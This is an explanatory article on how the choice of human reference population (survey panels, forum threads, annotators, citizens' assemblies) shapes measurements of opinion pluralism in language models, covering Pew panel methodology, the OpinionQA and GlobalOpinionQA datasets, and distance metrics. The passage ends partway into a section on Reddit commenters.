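# Whose Opinions Count as the Reference Population in Evaluations of AI Pluralism

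## What is a reference population, and why does it matter?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer many questions on which people disagree. Users ask them whether the state should restrict guns, whether a city should close streets to cars, or who was in the wrong in a family quarrel. In the past few years, researchers have built tests, called pluralism evaluations, that measure how closely the answers reflect the range or spread of human views.

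The reference population is the group whose opinions an evaluation uses as the standard to compare a model against. It could come from survey panels, whose members answer questionnaires; discussion threads on online forums; annotator pools, whose members companies and researchers recruit, usually for pay, to rate or label text; or citizens' assemblies, whose members are picked by lottery to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

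The reference population is often not the target population, which is the group the evaluation is meant to describe. Researchers may draw conclusions about "Americans" or "people" from a thousand or so paid participants, or from whoever happened to comment in a thread. This matters because the distribution of opinions differs between groups, and a finding of bias is always a comparison with some group. If a model is found to lean left, it leans left relative to the reference population, and choosing a different one can make the measured bias larger or smaller, or reverse its direction.

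### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers use "pluralistic" for three different behaviours, each of which requires different data from people. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines all three.

A model shows Overton pluralism if its response covers the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. To get the set of views needed to test for it, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers into clusters, and then polling again to find out which clusters people consider reasonable. Under their definition, an answer can count as reasonable because there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or because "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. An evaluator can't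 apply the second criterion without specifying a population.

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a requested perspective, such as that of a Catholic or someone who puts liberty first. To test it, an evaluator needs evidence of how people with that perspective respond, because a model that changes its answer may have only swapped its default for a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers with and without the instruction to take that perspective. The instruction moved the model towards the group only if the distance is smaller with it.

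Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer about as often as a stated population gives it, so the evaluator needs to know the prevalence of each view, meaning the share of that population who hold it. Of the three definitions, this is the only one that cannot be stated without naming a reference population. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose answers should make up the target distribution for a general-purpose model like ChatGPT, but they leave the question open.

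Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the Overton, steerable and distributional tests with one question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton test checks whether the response includes expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. In a steerable test, evaluators tell the model to prioritize people with limited mobility and check whether it does. A distributional test checks whether the model's answers match the split of views in a population, for instance 50, 30 and 20 percent. Passing one test does not mean passing the others. A response can offer a dozen views, including several that nobody in the population supports, and a model can match a national split while misrepresenting groups within the country.

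### From a public to a recorded opinion

A retired bus driver in that city might want more car-free streets, with exemptions for people who cannot walk far. If an evaluator wants to know what the city's adults think, she belongs to the target population, but that alone does not put her opinion in a dataset.

Survey researchers typically classify errors using the Total Survey Error framework. It separates errors of representation, which concern who ends up in the data, from errors of measurement, which concern the gap between what people think and what the data record. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck et al., 2019) adapts the framework to online platforms, where researchers collect what users have already written instead of asking them questions.

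The first obstacle is the sampling frame, the list or channel through which people could enter the data. If the frame is a telephone list and the bus driver is not on it, she cannot be selected, however many people the researcher calls. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting skewed samples, describes the classic case, the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The magazine sampled 10 million people from a frame that did not match the voters, and it mispredicted the election. On a forum, the frame is the platform, which contains the people who chose to register, along with bots and business accounts.

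Next the researcher draws a sample, which introduces sampling error, the part of the error that shrinks as the sample grows. Then some of the people invited refuse to take part. On a forum, the equivalent is a member who reads but never posts. Sen and colleagues point out that in practice nobody can tell such a member from someone who never joined.

If the bus driver does respond, the format limits how much of her opinion she can express. The question "Should the city expand car-free streets: agree or disagree?" leaves no room for her exemption, and she may also shade her answer towards what seems respectable. On platforms, the constraints include length limits, buttons that only allow approval, local norms, and strict moderation that leads people to censor themselves. Sen and colleagues call the resulting distortions platform affordances error. Annotators can have even less choice, because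 many rating tasks involve comparing responses written by a model. As Wu and Bodhwani observe, raters cannot select a viewpoint that none of the responses express. A dataset can therefore contain a narrow range of opinions even when its participants are very diverse.

The last losses come when researchers turn responses into data. If they collect posts by keyword, they miss people who use other words, such as teenagers with their own terms for the president. Researchers who use surveys also have to decide how to count the answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built their human standard from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, they added up respondents' answers using weights that Pew had assigned to correct for sampling biases. They treated refusals separately from the main comparison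 because "refused" doesn't fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes OvertonBench, a benchmark that combines these steps. The researchers recruited 1,208 English-speaking participants in the United States through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid research participants. They matched the sample to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, and balanced it by political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in 75 to 300 characters, rated how well eight models' responses represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people by their voting patterns, and the researchers counted each group as one viewpoint.

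The 1,208 participants each answered three of the 60 questions, so each question drew about 60 people on average. One of the six viewpoints that the team found on gun control, a mixed position, had the support of about 5 percent, or roughly three people if that question drew the average number. A view held by one adult in a hundred would quite often have had no supporters among the 60. It would then be missing from the standard, and a model that left it out would not score any lower.

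### Three ways to measure the gap

Once there is a human standard, the evaluator needs a number for how far the model is from it. Write P(y) for the share of the reference population that gives answer y, and Q(y) for the share of the model's answers that are y. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over all answers y

It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. It ignores how close the answers are to one another.

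That is a real drawback with survey scales. Santurkar and colleagues give the case of a question on which every human answers "a great deal". One model always says "a fair amount" and another always says "not at all". Total variation puts both at the maximum distance of 1, although the first is nearly right. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the minimum cost of turning one distribution into the other when moving an answer further along the scale costs more. If the answers carry the numbers 1 to N, it is

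W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, summed over k from 1 to N − 1

where F_P(k) is the share of people whose answer is number k or lower, and F_Q(k) is the same for the model. Dividing by N − 1 puts the result between 0 and 1. On a four-step scale the first model now scores one third and the second scores 1. Wasserstein distance, used this way, ignores any difference in the size of the steps: moving from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts exactly as much as moving into "not at all".

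Overton pluralism calls for a different kind of measure, since its standard is a set of views. If H is the set of views found among people and M the set that the model's response represents, then

Coverage = (number of views in both M and H) ÷ (number of views in H)

Coverage gives every view equal weight, no matter how many people hold it. In the gun control example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, about 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws. A response that reflects only that view and the mixed position covers two of the six views, so it scores 0.33. Weighting each view by the share of participants who hold it raises the score to about 0.66. The evaluator also has to decide when a view counts as represented. In OvertonBench, a view is represented when the people who hold it rate the response at least 4 out of 5 on average.

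A second weakness of plain coverage is that a model can raise its score by listing every view it can generate. Wu and Bodhwani would pair coverage with validity, the share of the model's views that people actually hold. A model can score high on one and low on the other. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) applied similar measures to Harry Potter fan fiction, using the distance between texts instead of a list of views. Across five fairly small open models, nearly 97 percent of the generated passages fell within the range of human writing, but they covered only 47 percent of the human passages. A fresh sample of human writing of the same size covered about 89 percent. This human baseline is a useful check on any coverage score, because even people from the same population do not cover one another completely.

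None of these numbers shows whether errors cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other agree with a statement. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still produces 50 percent agreement overall. Its total variation distance is 0 from the whole population but 0.6 from each group.

The measures also take one question at a time, so they ignore how a person's answers to different questions are related. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a measure by Kumagae and Kaneko that compares whole profiles of answers. They tested six models on two American social surveys, and every model left some human respondents without a near match. Under their main settings, the models did worse than a crude baseline that drew each answer independently from the overall distribution of human answers to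 that question.

### One model, four references

An invented example shows how much the choice of reference population can affect a model's measured distance from it. A model agrees with a statement 70 percent of the time. The rate of agreement is 50 percent among survey respondents, 75 percent among opinions expressed in a forum, 65 percent among annotators, and 58 percent in a citizens' assembly. With only two possible answers, the total variation distance between the model and a reference population is the difference between their rates of agreement. For the survey, it is ½(|0.50 − 0.70| + |0.50 − 0.30|) = 0.20. The Wasserstein distance is the same, because a two-answer scale has a single step.

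| Reference population | Share who agree | Model minus reference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 50% | +20 points | 0.20 |
| Forum | 75% | −5 points | 0.05 |
| Annotators | 65% | +5 points | 0.05 |
| Assembly | 58% | +12 points | 0.12 |

The same model is heavily biased towards agreement when compared with the survey, but slightly biased towards disagreement when compared with the forum. It is equally far from the forum and the annotators, but in opposite directions, so reporting the distance without its sign hides the difference. If a developer trained the model down to 50 percent agreement to match the survey, its distance from the survey would fall to zero, but its distance from the forum would rise from 0.05 to 0.25.

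An unweighted Overton test, which measures coverage, gives a response the same score against all four sources, because both positions have supporters in each. A response that sets out both positions scores 1.0, and one that argues only for agreement scores 0.5. Wrong proportions in a source therefore matter less to this test than a missing view. Weighting the positions by prevalence makes the score depend on the source's proportions again, so the one-sided response would score 0.50 against the survey and 0.75 against the forum.

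More than one of the four figures may be correct, because the sources differ in both who takes part and what the participants do. The survey figure would come from private answers, perhaps by people who had never thought about the matter, and the assembly figure from people who had heard evidence and argued about it. The forum figure depends on whether the researcher counted comments, commenters or votes. The model's 70 percent needs the same scrutiny, since Wu and Bodhwani warn of differences between the probabilities a model assigns to answer options, the answers it gives when sampled repeatedly and the percentages it reports when asked.

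Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's alignment with human opinion depends on whom it is measured against. They offer their measure as a way to probe model behaviour and warn against optimising for it indiscriminately. On some questions, such as abortion, no model could match the opinions of both Democrats and Republicans.

Another response is to do without a human reference. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) study how models narrow the range of climate solutions they mention by comparing each finished model with its base version, before it was trained to be an assistant. They chose this baseline partly because human text would introduce confounds, such as who was sampled and what audience the writers had in mind. The comparison cleanly isolates which topics the later training pushes aside, but it cannot establish how many people care about those topics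 or who they are.

### Separating the objective from the people

Wu and Bodhwani's review, which covers work available up to 14 October 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to sort this literature by whose opinions it uses. They argue that researchers often conflate two questions: what a model should do with disagreement, and whose judgements define success. They call the first the objective, which has the three values already described. They call the second the human reference and divide it into aggregate populations, countries and regions, and subgroups such as age or religious groups. An aggregate population is any defined population that the evaluator does not split up further, so the adults of a single country can count as one.

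They found 70 relevant works. Of these, 29 papers stated or tested both an objective and a human reference clearly enough to classify. Some fall under more than one heading, so there are 38 assignments in total.

| Objective | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The top row shows that all the eligible Overton work used an aggregate population. The review found no eligible paper that drew up separate sets of views for several countries or groups and checked whether a model covers each set. OvertonBench took all its participants from the United States, but it counts as aggregate because it neither compared countries nor set separate standards for groups within the country. For a group-by-group evaluation, Wu and Bodhwani suggest putting the same contested question to several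 well-sampled groups, collecting views from each, and recording which views each group endorses or considers reasonable.

The counts deserve some caution. A single coder classified the papers, no second reader checked the decisions, and the reviewers say that an empty cell means only that their search found nothing eligible. One of the four Overton assignments is also a judgement call. Yang and colleagues describe their fan fiction study as distributional, but the review classifies it as Overton because the study measures coverage and never compares frequencies. Moving it would leave three Overton papers, and the basic pattern would still hold, though it would rest on a very small number of papers.

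The classification has a more basic limit for choosing among surveys, forums, annotators and assemblies. It records how finely an evaluator divides the population, but not how the evaluator reached it. The four papers in the Overton cell, for example, used different sources. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used paid participants from Prolific. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, scored their models on the same 60 questions and the opinions that participants had written, with another model predicting the ratings. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, split discussions that people were already having into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's response covered. Yang and colleagues used answers to creativity tests and fan fiction.

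All four count as "aggregate population", but they have little else in common as samples of humanity. Wu and Bodhwani recognise this problem when they discuss the individual datasets, noting that a coverage score can include only the views that the collection method elicited. They ask researchers to report the sampling frame and how they collected judgements alongside every result. A reader who has only the label cannot tell whether a missing view was absent from the model or never reached the people who set the standard.

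## Whose views do survey panels record?

Survey panels are the best documented of the four sources. A panel is a group of people who answer questionnaires repeatedly. Probability panels recruit by random selection, so their organisers know each person's chance of being invited. Opt-in panels consist of people who signed themselves up, usually for a reward. Evaluators use both kinds. OvertonBench recruited its participants on Prolific, an opt-in panel, whereas two widely used datasets, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, draw on surveys that aim for random selection.

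### How Pew recruits and weights its panel

The human answers in OpinionQA come from the American Trends Panel, which Pew has been recruiting since 2014. Roughly once a year, Pew draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's list of addresses and sends each one a letter and an incentive to reply. Pew asks for the adult with the next birthday so that households don't choose who takes part. The list covers an estimated 90 to 98 percent of the population, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). The target population is adults living outside institutions, which excludes prisoners and nursing home residents, and Pew interviews only in English and Spanish.

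Random selection decides who gets a letter, but not who replies. Pew's figures for its survey of August 2026 show where people drop out. About 12 percent responded to the recruitment survey. Of those whom Pew then invited to join the panel, 74 percent agreed, and 40 percent of those who agreed were still active members when the August survey began. Finally, 92 percent of the members whom Pew sampled answered it. The cumulative response rate is the product of the four:

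0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.92 ≈ 0.033

Only about 3 percent of the people Pew Research Center set out to reach ended up in the data. The response rate among panel members, here 92 percent, varies between waves, as Pew calls each survey of the panel, but this makes little difference to the cumulative rate. Pew reported a response rate of 86 percent for June 2026 and 95 percent for April, and the cumulative rate was 3 percent both times.

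Pew corrects for some of these losses by weighting. Each member starts with a weight based on their chance of recruitment. Pew adjusts the weights until the panel matches known population figures, then does the same for the people who answered a particular wave, and trims the most extreme weights. The population figures cover age, education, race, religion, party, internet use, volunteering, and turnout and vote choice in the 2024 election. Error remains if the people who refuse hold different opinions from respondents who match them on all of those measures.

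Survey estimates are also less precise for small groups. The August wave had 5,166 respondents and a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. Only 252 of them were born in 2001 or later, and the margin for that group is 7.5 points. An evaluator could therefore measure a gap of several points between a model and young Americans even if the model matched them exactly.

### How accurate are the two kinds of panel?

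A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. One way to check is to ask panel members about things the government already measures. Pew did this in the summer of 2021 with 29,937 adults, divided among three probability panels, including its own, and three opt-in samples from unnamed suppliers. It weighted all six the same way and compared the results with 28 official benchmarks on subjects such as voting, health, work and family. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average absolute error of 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability panels. Absolute error is the gap between estimate and benchmark, regardless of direction.

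The gap between the two kinds of panel depends heavily on the group. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* breaks the errors down, using the 25 benchmarks that exist for subgroups:

| Group | Opt-in error (points) | Probability panel error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Black adults (non-Hispanic) | 7.2 | 3.8 |
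| High school education or less | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Ages 65 and over | 2.6 | between 1.7 and 2.6 |

Pew Research Center attributes much of the error in opt-in surveys to bogus respondents, people who click through a survey to collect the reward. In official data, 0.1 percent of adults had received at least three of four government benefits (food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation). In the opt-in samples, 6 to 9 percent said they had, including 15 to 18 percent of those who gave their age as 18 to 29. People who answer "yes" to everything probably misreport their age and ethnicity too, perhaps because they guess which answers will qualify them for a survey. In another opt-in survey, Pew found that 24 percent of self-described Hispanic respondents claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, although the actual share of Americans with one rounds to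 zero.

Bogus respondents are a worse problem than ordinary underrepresentation, because an evaluator who selects the "young Hispanic" respondents may be collecting answers from people who are neither young nor Hispanic. Screening helps to some extent. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three methods on 11,114 opt-in respondents surveyed in November 2024. Trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station, flagged 18 percent of the sample. Removing those people cut the share who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions from 7 percent to 1 percent. Matching respondents to a national voter file raised that share to 12 percent. Many honest people had declined to give their names, while some bogus respondents supplied details that matched a real voter.

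Official benchmarks are nearly all facts about people's lives. No agency counts opinions on abortion, so there is only indirect evidence that probability panels also record opinions more accurately. Pew Research Center reports that 48 percent of adults under 30 opposed legal abortion in an opt-in poll, compared with 26 percent in Pew's own panel and 27 percent in another probability-based survey. A model that answered exactly as Pew's young adults did would seem 22 points too liberal when measured against the opt-in poll. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes the same opt-in poll's finding that a substantial share of young Americans denied the Holocaust. Very few did so in Pew's panel.

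Probability panels overrepresent people who are active in politics. All three in the 2021 study overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, although Pew had already weighted for volunteering and voter registration. The opt-in samples were within 3 points. Pew now weights for turnout too, which corrects the turnout estimate, but the panel may still misrepresent non-voters' opinions.

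Verasight, a survey company, argues that nonresponse biases probability samples too. It points to 81 such samples, all of which overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. If nonresponse had been random, some should have underestimated it. Verasight also cites an analysis of the 2020 American National Election Study, in which Trump supporters were less likely to respond even though the response rate was 36.7 percent. Dutwin (2025), who runs a probability panel at the research organisation NORC, accepts that opt-in samples often come close to national benchmarks, but finds them less stable for subgroups.

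Everyone in this dispute, including Pew, has a stake in one kind of panel, but Dutwin's distinction still fits the 2021 numbers well. When the reference is a national average, the choice of panel may shift it by a few points. Steerable pluralism instead uses the opinion of a particular group as the standard, and an opt-in panel can be badly wrong about the groups that are hardest to recruit by post. Pew did not name its suppliers, so its error figures can't be attributed to Prolific or any other supplier.

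### OpinionQA and the models of 2023

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 survey waves that Pew's panel answered between 2017 and 2021. The dataset has 1,498 multiple-choice questions and gives the distribution of answers for the US public and for 60 groups defined by 12 traits such as age, income, religion and party. They used it to test nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the questions and the method.

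A survey has thousands of respondents but a model is a single system, so the team needed a way to get a distribution of answers from it. They gave the model a question with lettered options and recorded the log probability it assigned to each letter as the next piece of text. Leaving out the option to refuse, they exponentiated these numbers and rescaled them to add up to 1. In their example, the question is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The log probabilities are −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", and −13.4 and −14.8 for the two remaining answers. Since e^−0.6 is about 0.55 and e^−0.8 is about 0.45, the model's "opinion" is 55 percent "a great deal" and 45 percent "a fair amount", with almost nothing for the other two answers.

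"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" scores a model against a group by subtracting the scaled Wasserstein distance from 1 and averaging over questions, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. The same formula can compare two groups of people, which gives a baseline for judging the models' scores. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

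The models resembled different groups depending on their training. The base models, trained only to predict internet text, were closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models that were further trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, wealthy, well-educated and non-religious people. These groups resemble the pool of workers who supplied OpenAI's feedback, many of whom had college degrees and almost none of whom were over 65. The workers may have caused the shift, but the resemblance doesn't prove it, and AI21's feedback-trained model still behaved like a base model. All nine models poorly represented people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers.

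One of the feedback-trained models, text-davinci-003, also typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. Its answers matched the most common opinion among liberals and moderates, but not the spread of opinion within either group. An evaluator who compared only the most popular answers would have called it highly representative of Democrats. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) warns of a related problem in human data, where majority answers can make two groups look further apart than their full distributions do.

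Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, using 500 questions on which the groups often disagree. Most models moved closer to the group they were imitating, but the improvement was modest and roughly equal across groups, so groups that were poorly represented at first still lagged behind the others. Later studies, including *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025), have often used a 500-question subset of this kind instead of the full dataset. Because the subset favours questions that divide Americans, scores on it do not apply to the full dataset.

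### Do newer models show the same lean?

Some models match the survey answers of one political side more closely than the other's, though the difference can be small and depends on further training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports OpinionQA scores for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, of 0.709 against left-leaning respondents and 0.662 against right-leaning ones. The difference of 0.047 is about a seventh of one step on a four-point answer scale. It is also much smaller than the model's distance from either side, which was around 0.3. Further training on right-leaning economic material reduced the difference to 0.008, and training on left-leaning material raised it to more than 0.07, even when the material was about music.

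Newer work has also distinguished answering as a person would from predicting how people answer, which early studies tended to treat as one task. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested both on 59 questions about the economy from Wave 54 of Pew's panel. They used three pairs of open models, each with a base version and a version trained further as an assistant. In the first task, the model gave interview answers in its own words, another model sorted these into Pew's answer options, and the researchers added them up. In the second, the model stated what percentage of people would choose each option.

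In interviews, the base model's answers were closer to the public's in all three pairs. The base models' total variation distance from the survey averaged about 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the assistant versions. Spreading answers evenly over the four options would have scored 0.27, so the base models did little better than that on this measure. They did better on Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for near misses. The assistant versions roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their real size.

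In the prediction task, the assistant versions usually did better. Claude Opus 4.6, which the team tested only on this task, did best, with a distance of 0.142. Results from late 2026 show that current models have become good at this task. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted how groups differ from the national figure in the newest European opinion surveys. They got the direction right for 79 to 83 percent of the 382 differences too large to be sampling noise, with a prediction of no difference scored as half right. Their average total variation distance from the real answers was about 0.06.

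At that level of accuracy, errors in the reference matter as much as errors in the model. Pew found an average error of 2.6 points for probability panels, which on a yes/no question is a total variation distance of 0.026. For young adults in opt-in samples, the distance would be 0.112, nearly twice that between the Claude models and the European surveys. This comparison is rough, because the models answered different questions about different people, but it suggests that an opt-in panel would be too inaccurate to measure such a model's remaining error on young adults.

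### Extending the comparison to other countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a global counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, with 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The World Values Survey requires a random, nationally representative sample of at least 1,200 adults in each country.

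The team, based at Anthropic, compared one of the company's own models with the average answers of each country. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the country's distribution of answers, Q the model's, and M the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) ÷ M(y)), summed over all answers y

The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when they have no answer in common. Like total variation, it ignores the order of the answers, so its scores cannot be compared with those from OpinionQA.

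The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they were far more one-sided than the answers of people anywhere. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

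Asking the model how someone from a named country would respond brought its answers closer overall to those of people in that country, but the answers were sometimes stereotyped. When told to answer as a Russian, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent of Russians. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak those languages.

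Studies of newer models find a similar geographic pattern. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Liu, Kaneko and Chu of seven models on the World Values Survey in 64 countries. The best matches were the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and the worst were Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Czolgowski and Iyasele also compared small open models from the United States, Poland and China with survey respondents in those three countries. None was closest to its home population, which counts against the idea that a model favours the country where it was built. The worst match of any model with any country was between the Chinese model and Chinese respondents.

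They also retrained the Polish model on the five demographic profiles it had represented worst. Its error on them fell by 16.8 percent, but the profiles it represented worst were now older Chinese people instead of older Americans. The study had 63 profiles, or 21 per country. If a country had only the minimum sample of 1,200, each profile would be based on about 57 people, and the margin of error on an evenly split question would be about 13 points. Surveys let an evaluator divide the public into groups, but the groups quickly become too small for precise estimates.

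*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses GlobalOpinionQA to test a method that estimates a country's opinions by generating several perspectives within each demographic group. In 56.8 percent of the combinations of country and question, no answer had more than 60 percent support. In those cases, a model that always gives the most popular answer would leave out at least 40 percent of people.

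Wu and colleagues' version of the dataset spans 131 countries and 2,088 questions, but it has answers for only 28,763 combinations of country and question, roughly a tenth of those possible. The average question therefore has answers from only about 14 countries. A country's score is an average over the questions that pollsters asked there, so two countries can get different scores partly because their citizens answered different questions. Comparing countries only on questions that both were asked would remove this problem but would leave a much smaller dataset. Wu and colleagues also tried to check their results for subgroups, but 17 countries had no public data on individual respondents.

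### Objections to survey questions

Survey respondents are useful as a reference population because the pollster documents how they were selected, they all answer the same question, and they report their age, religion and politics, so an evaluator can compare groups. Most objections to using them concern the survey questions.

Experts choose both the topics and the permitted answers, so a view like the bus driver's may not match any option. According to Santurkar and colleagues, Pew's researchers often build the options from what people write in reply to open-ended questions in a pilot survey. They also test the wording in focus groups and interviews. This is a good defence of letting experts set the options when the aim is distributional pluralism, which needs everyone to choose from the same list. It works less well for Overton pluralism, because a pilot will turn up the common answers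 but a rare view is unlikely to get its own option, and the survey results then can't show that it exists.

The closed format also restricts the model. People rarely give a chatbot multiple-choice options in ordinary conversation, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to that setting. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) cites several later studies that found a model's apparent opinions depend heavily on how the question is asked. Durmus and colleagues point out that pollsters designed these questions for people, so it is uncertain what the questions measure in a language model.

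Some respondents may have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. Philip Converse made the classic case for this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed their answers so erratically that they seemed to be choosing at random. Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that much of this instability came from vague questions, which a person with settled views might answer differently on different days.

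Pollsters can check whether respondents have formed an opinion. One question in OpinionQA describes a future in which robots do most human jobs, then asks how much the respondent had heard or thought about the idea before that day. Other surveys offer "don't know" as an answer. Evaluators can easily discard this information. Suppose 40 percent agree with a statement, 30 percent disagree and 30 percent don't know. If the researcher drops the last group and rescales, the reference becomes 57 percent agreement, with no "don't know" share to compare with a model that admits uncertainty 30 percent of the time. Grief-Albert and colleagues, for example, dropped refusals and rescaled the rest.

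People may also hide opinions they expect others to disapprove of, and Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that Pew's panel has had this problem. Nearly all members now answer online without an interviewer, which should make it easier to answer candidly but can't guarantee that they will.

The survey waves are getting old. Wave 54, on economic inequality, dates from September 2019. *Necessary for What?* (2026) still used it in November 2026 to test models as recent as GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. Grief-Albert and colleagues, who used the same wave, acknowledge that opinions shift and that nobody knows which period a model's answers reflect. The meaning of a question can also change. One item in OpinionQA asks whether racist remarks have become more common "since President Trump was elected". The original respondents could only have taken this to mean the 2016 election, but a current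 model could take it to mean the 2024 one.

The fault is more in how researchers use surveys than in the surveys themselves. Pew had reached Wave 198 by August 2026, and the European study shows that evaluators can work with new releases. Old waves still have one use, since results from 2023 and 2026 are comparable only if the questions stay the same. An evaluator who wants both current opinions and comparable results can run the old questions alongside a recent wave and report the two distances separately.

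## Whose views do forum threads record?

People on a forum choose their own topics and write in their own words, so the retired bus driver could include her exemption. This avoids the main objection to survey questions, and threads are easy to collect in large numbers. But nobody draws a sample, so an evaluator has to work out afterwards who the participants were, often from little more than usernames.

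The usual source of forum threads is Reddit, which hosts separate forums on particular subjects. Researchers who study moral judgement often use one called r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA. A user describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict, usually "you're the asshole" or "not the asshole", and give their reasons.

### Who uses Reddit?

*Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 26 percent of American adults use Reddit, up from 18 percent in 2021. Some of the increase could be due to Pew's switch from telephone interviews to a mix of web, mail and phone. About 40 percent of college graduates use the site, compared with 28 percent of people with some college education and 15 percent of those with a high school education or less. Men are more likely to use it than women, and Democrats more likely than Republicans. Roughly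 half of adults under 30 use it, according to Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025).

Pew's newest figures, from August 2026, cover a narrower group, the people who regularly get news on Reddit. They come from Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026):

| Group | Share who regularly get news on Reddit |
|---|---|
| All US adults | 9% |
| Men | 12% |
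| Women | 6% |
| Ages 18–29 | 18% |
| Ages 30–49 | 12% |
| Ages 50–64 | 3% |
| Ages 65 and over | 1% |
| College graduates | 11% |
| Some college | 9% |
| High school or less | 6% |

Democrats were again more likely than Republicans to be in this group. A year earlier, Pew Research Center put the shares at 12 percent of Democrats and 7 percent of Republicans, including people who lean towards each party. Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) reports that 67 percent of Reddit's news audience in the same year were men, 85 percent were under 50, and 63 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

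Older people are the most obviously underrepresented group. If the bus driver is over 65, a thread about her city's streets will probably include very few people her age, and those few may be unusual for their age in other ways too. These surveys cover only US adults, so they can't show how many of a thread's participants live in other countries. Usernames don't show this either, so an evaluator who treats an English-language thread as American opinion is partly guessing.

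### From users to commenters

Pew's figures include people who only read, but the opinions in a thread come from the smaller group who write. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* that most AITA users express a verdict by upvoting someone else's comment.

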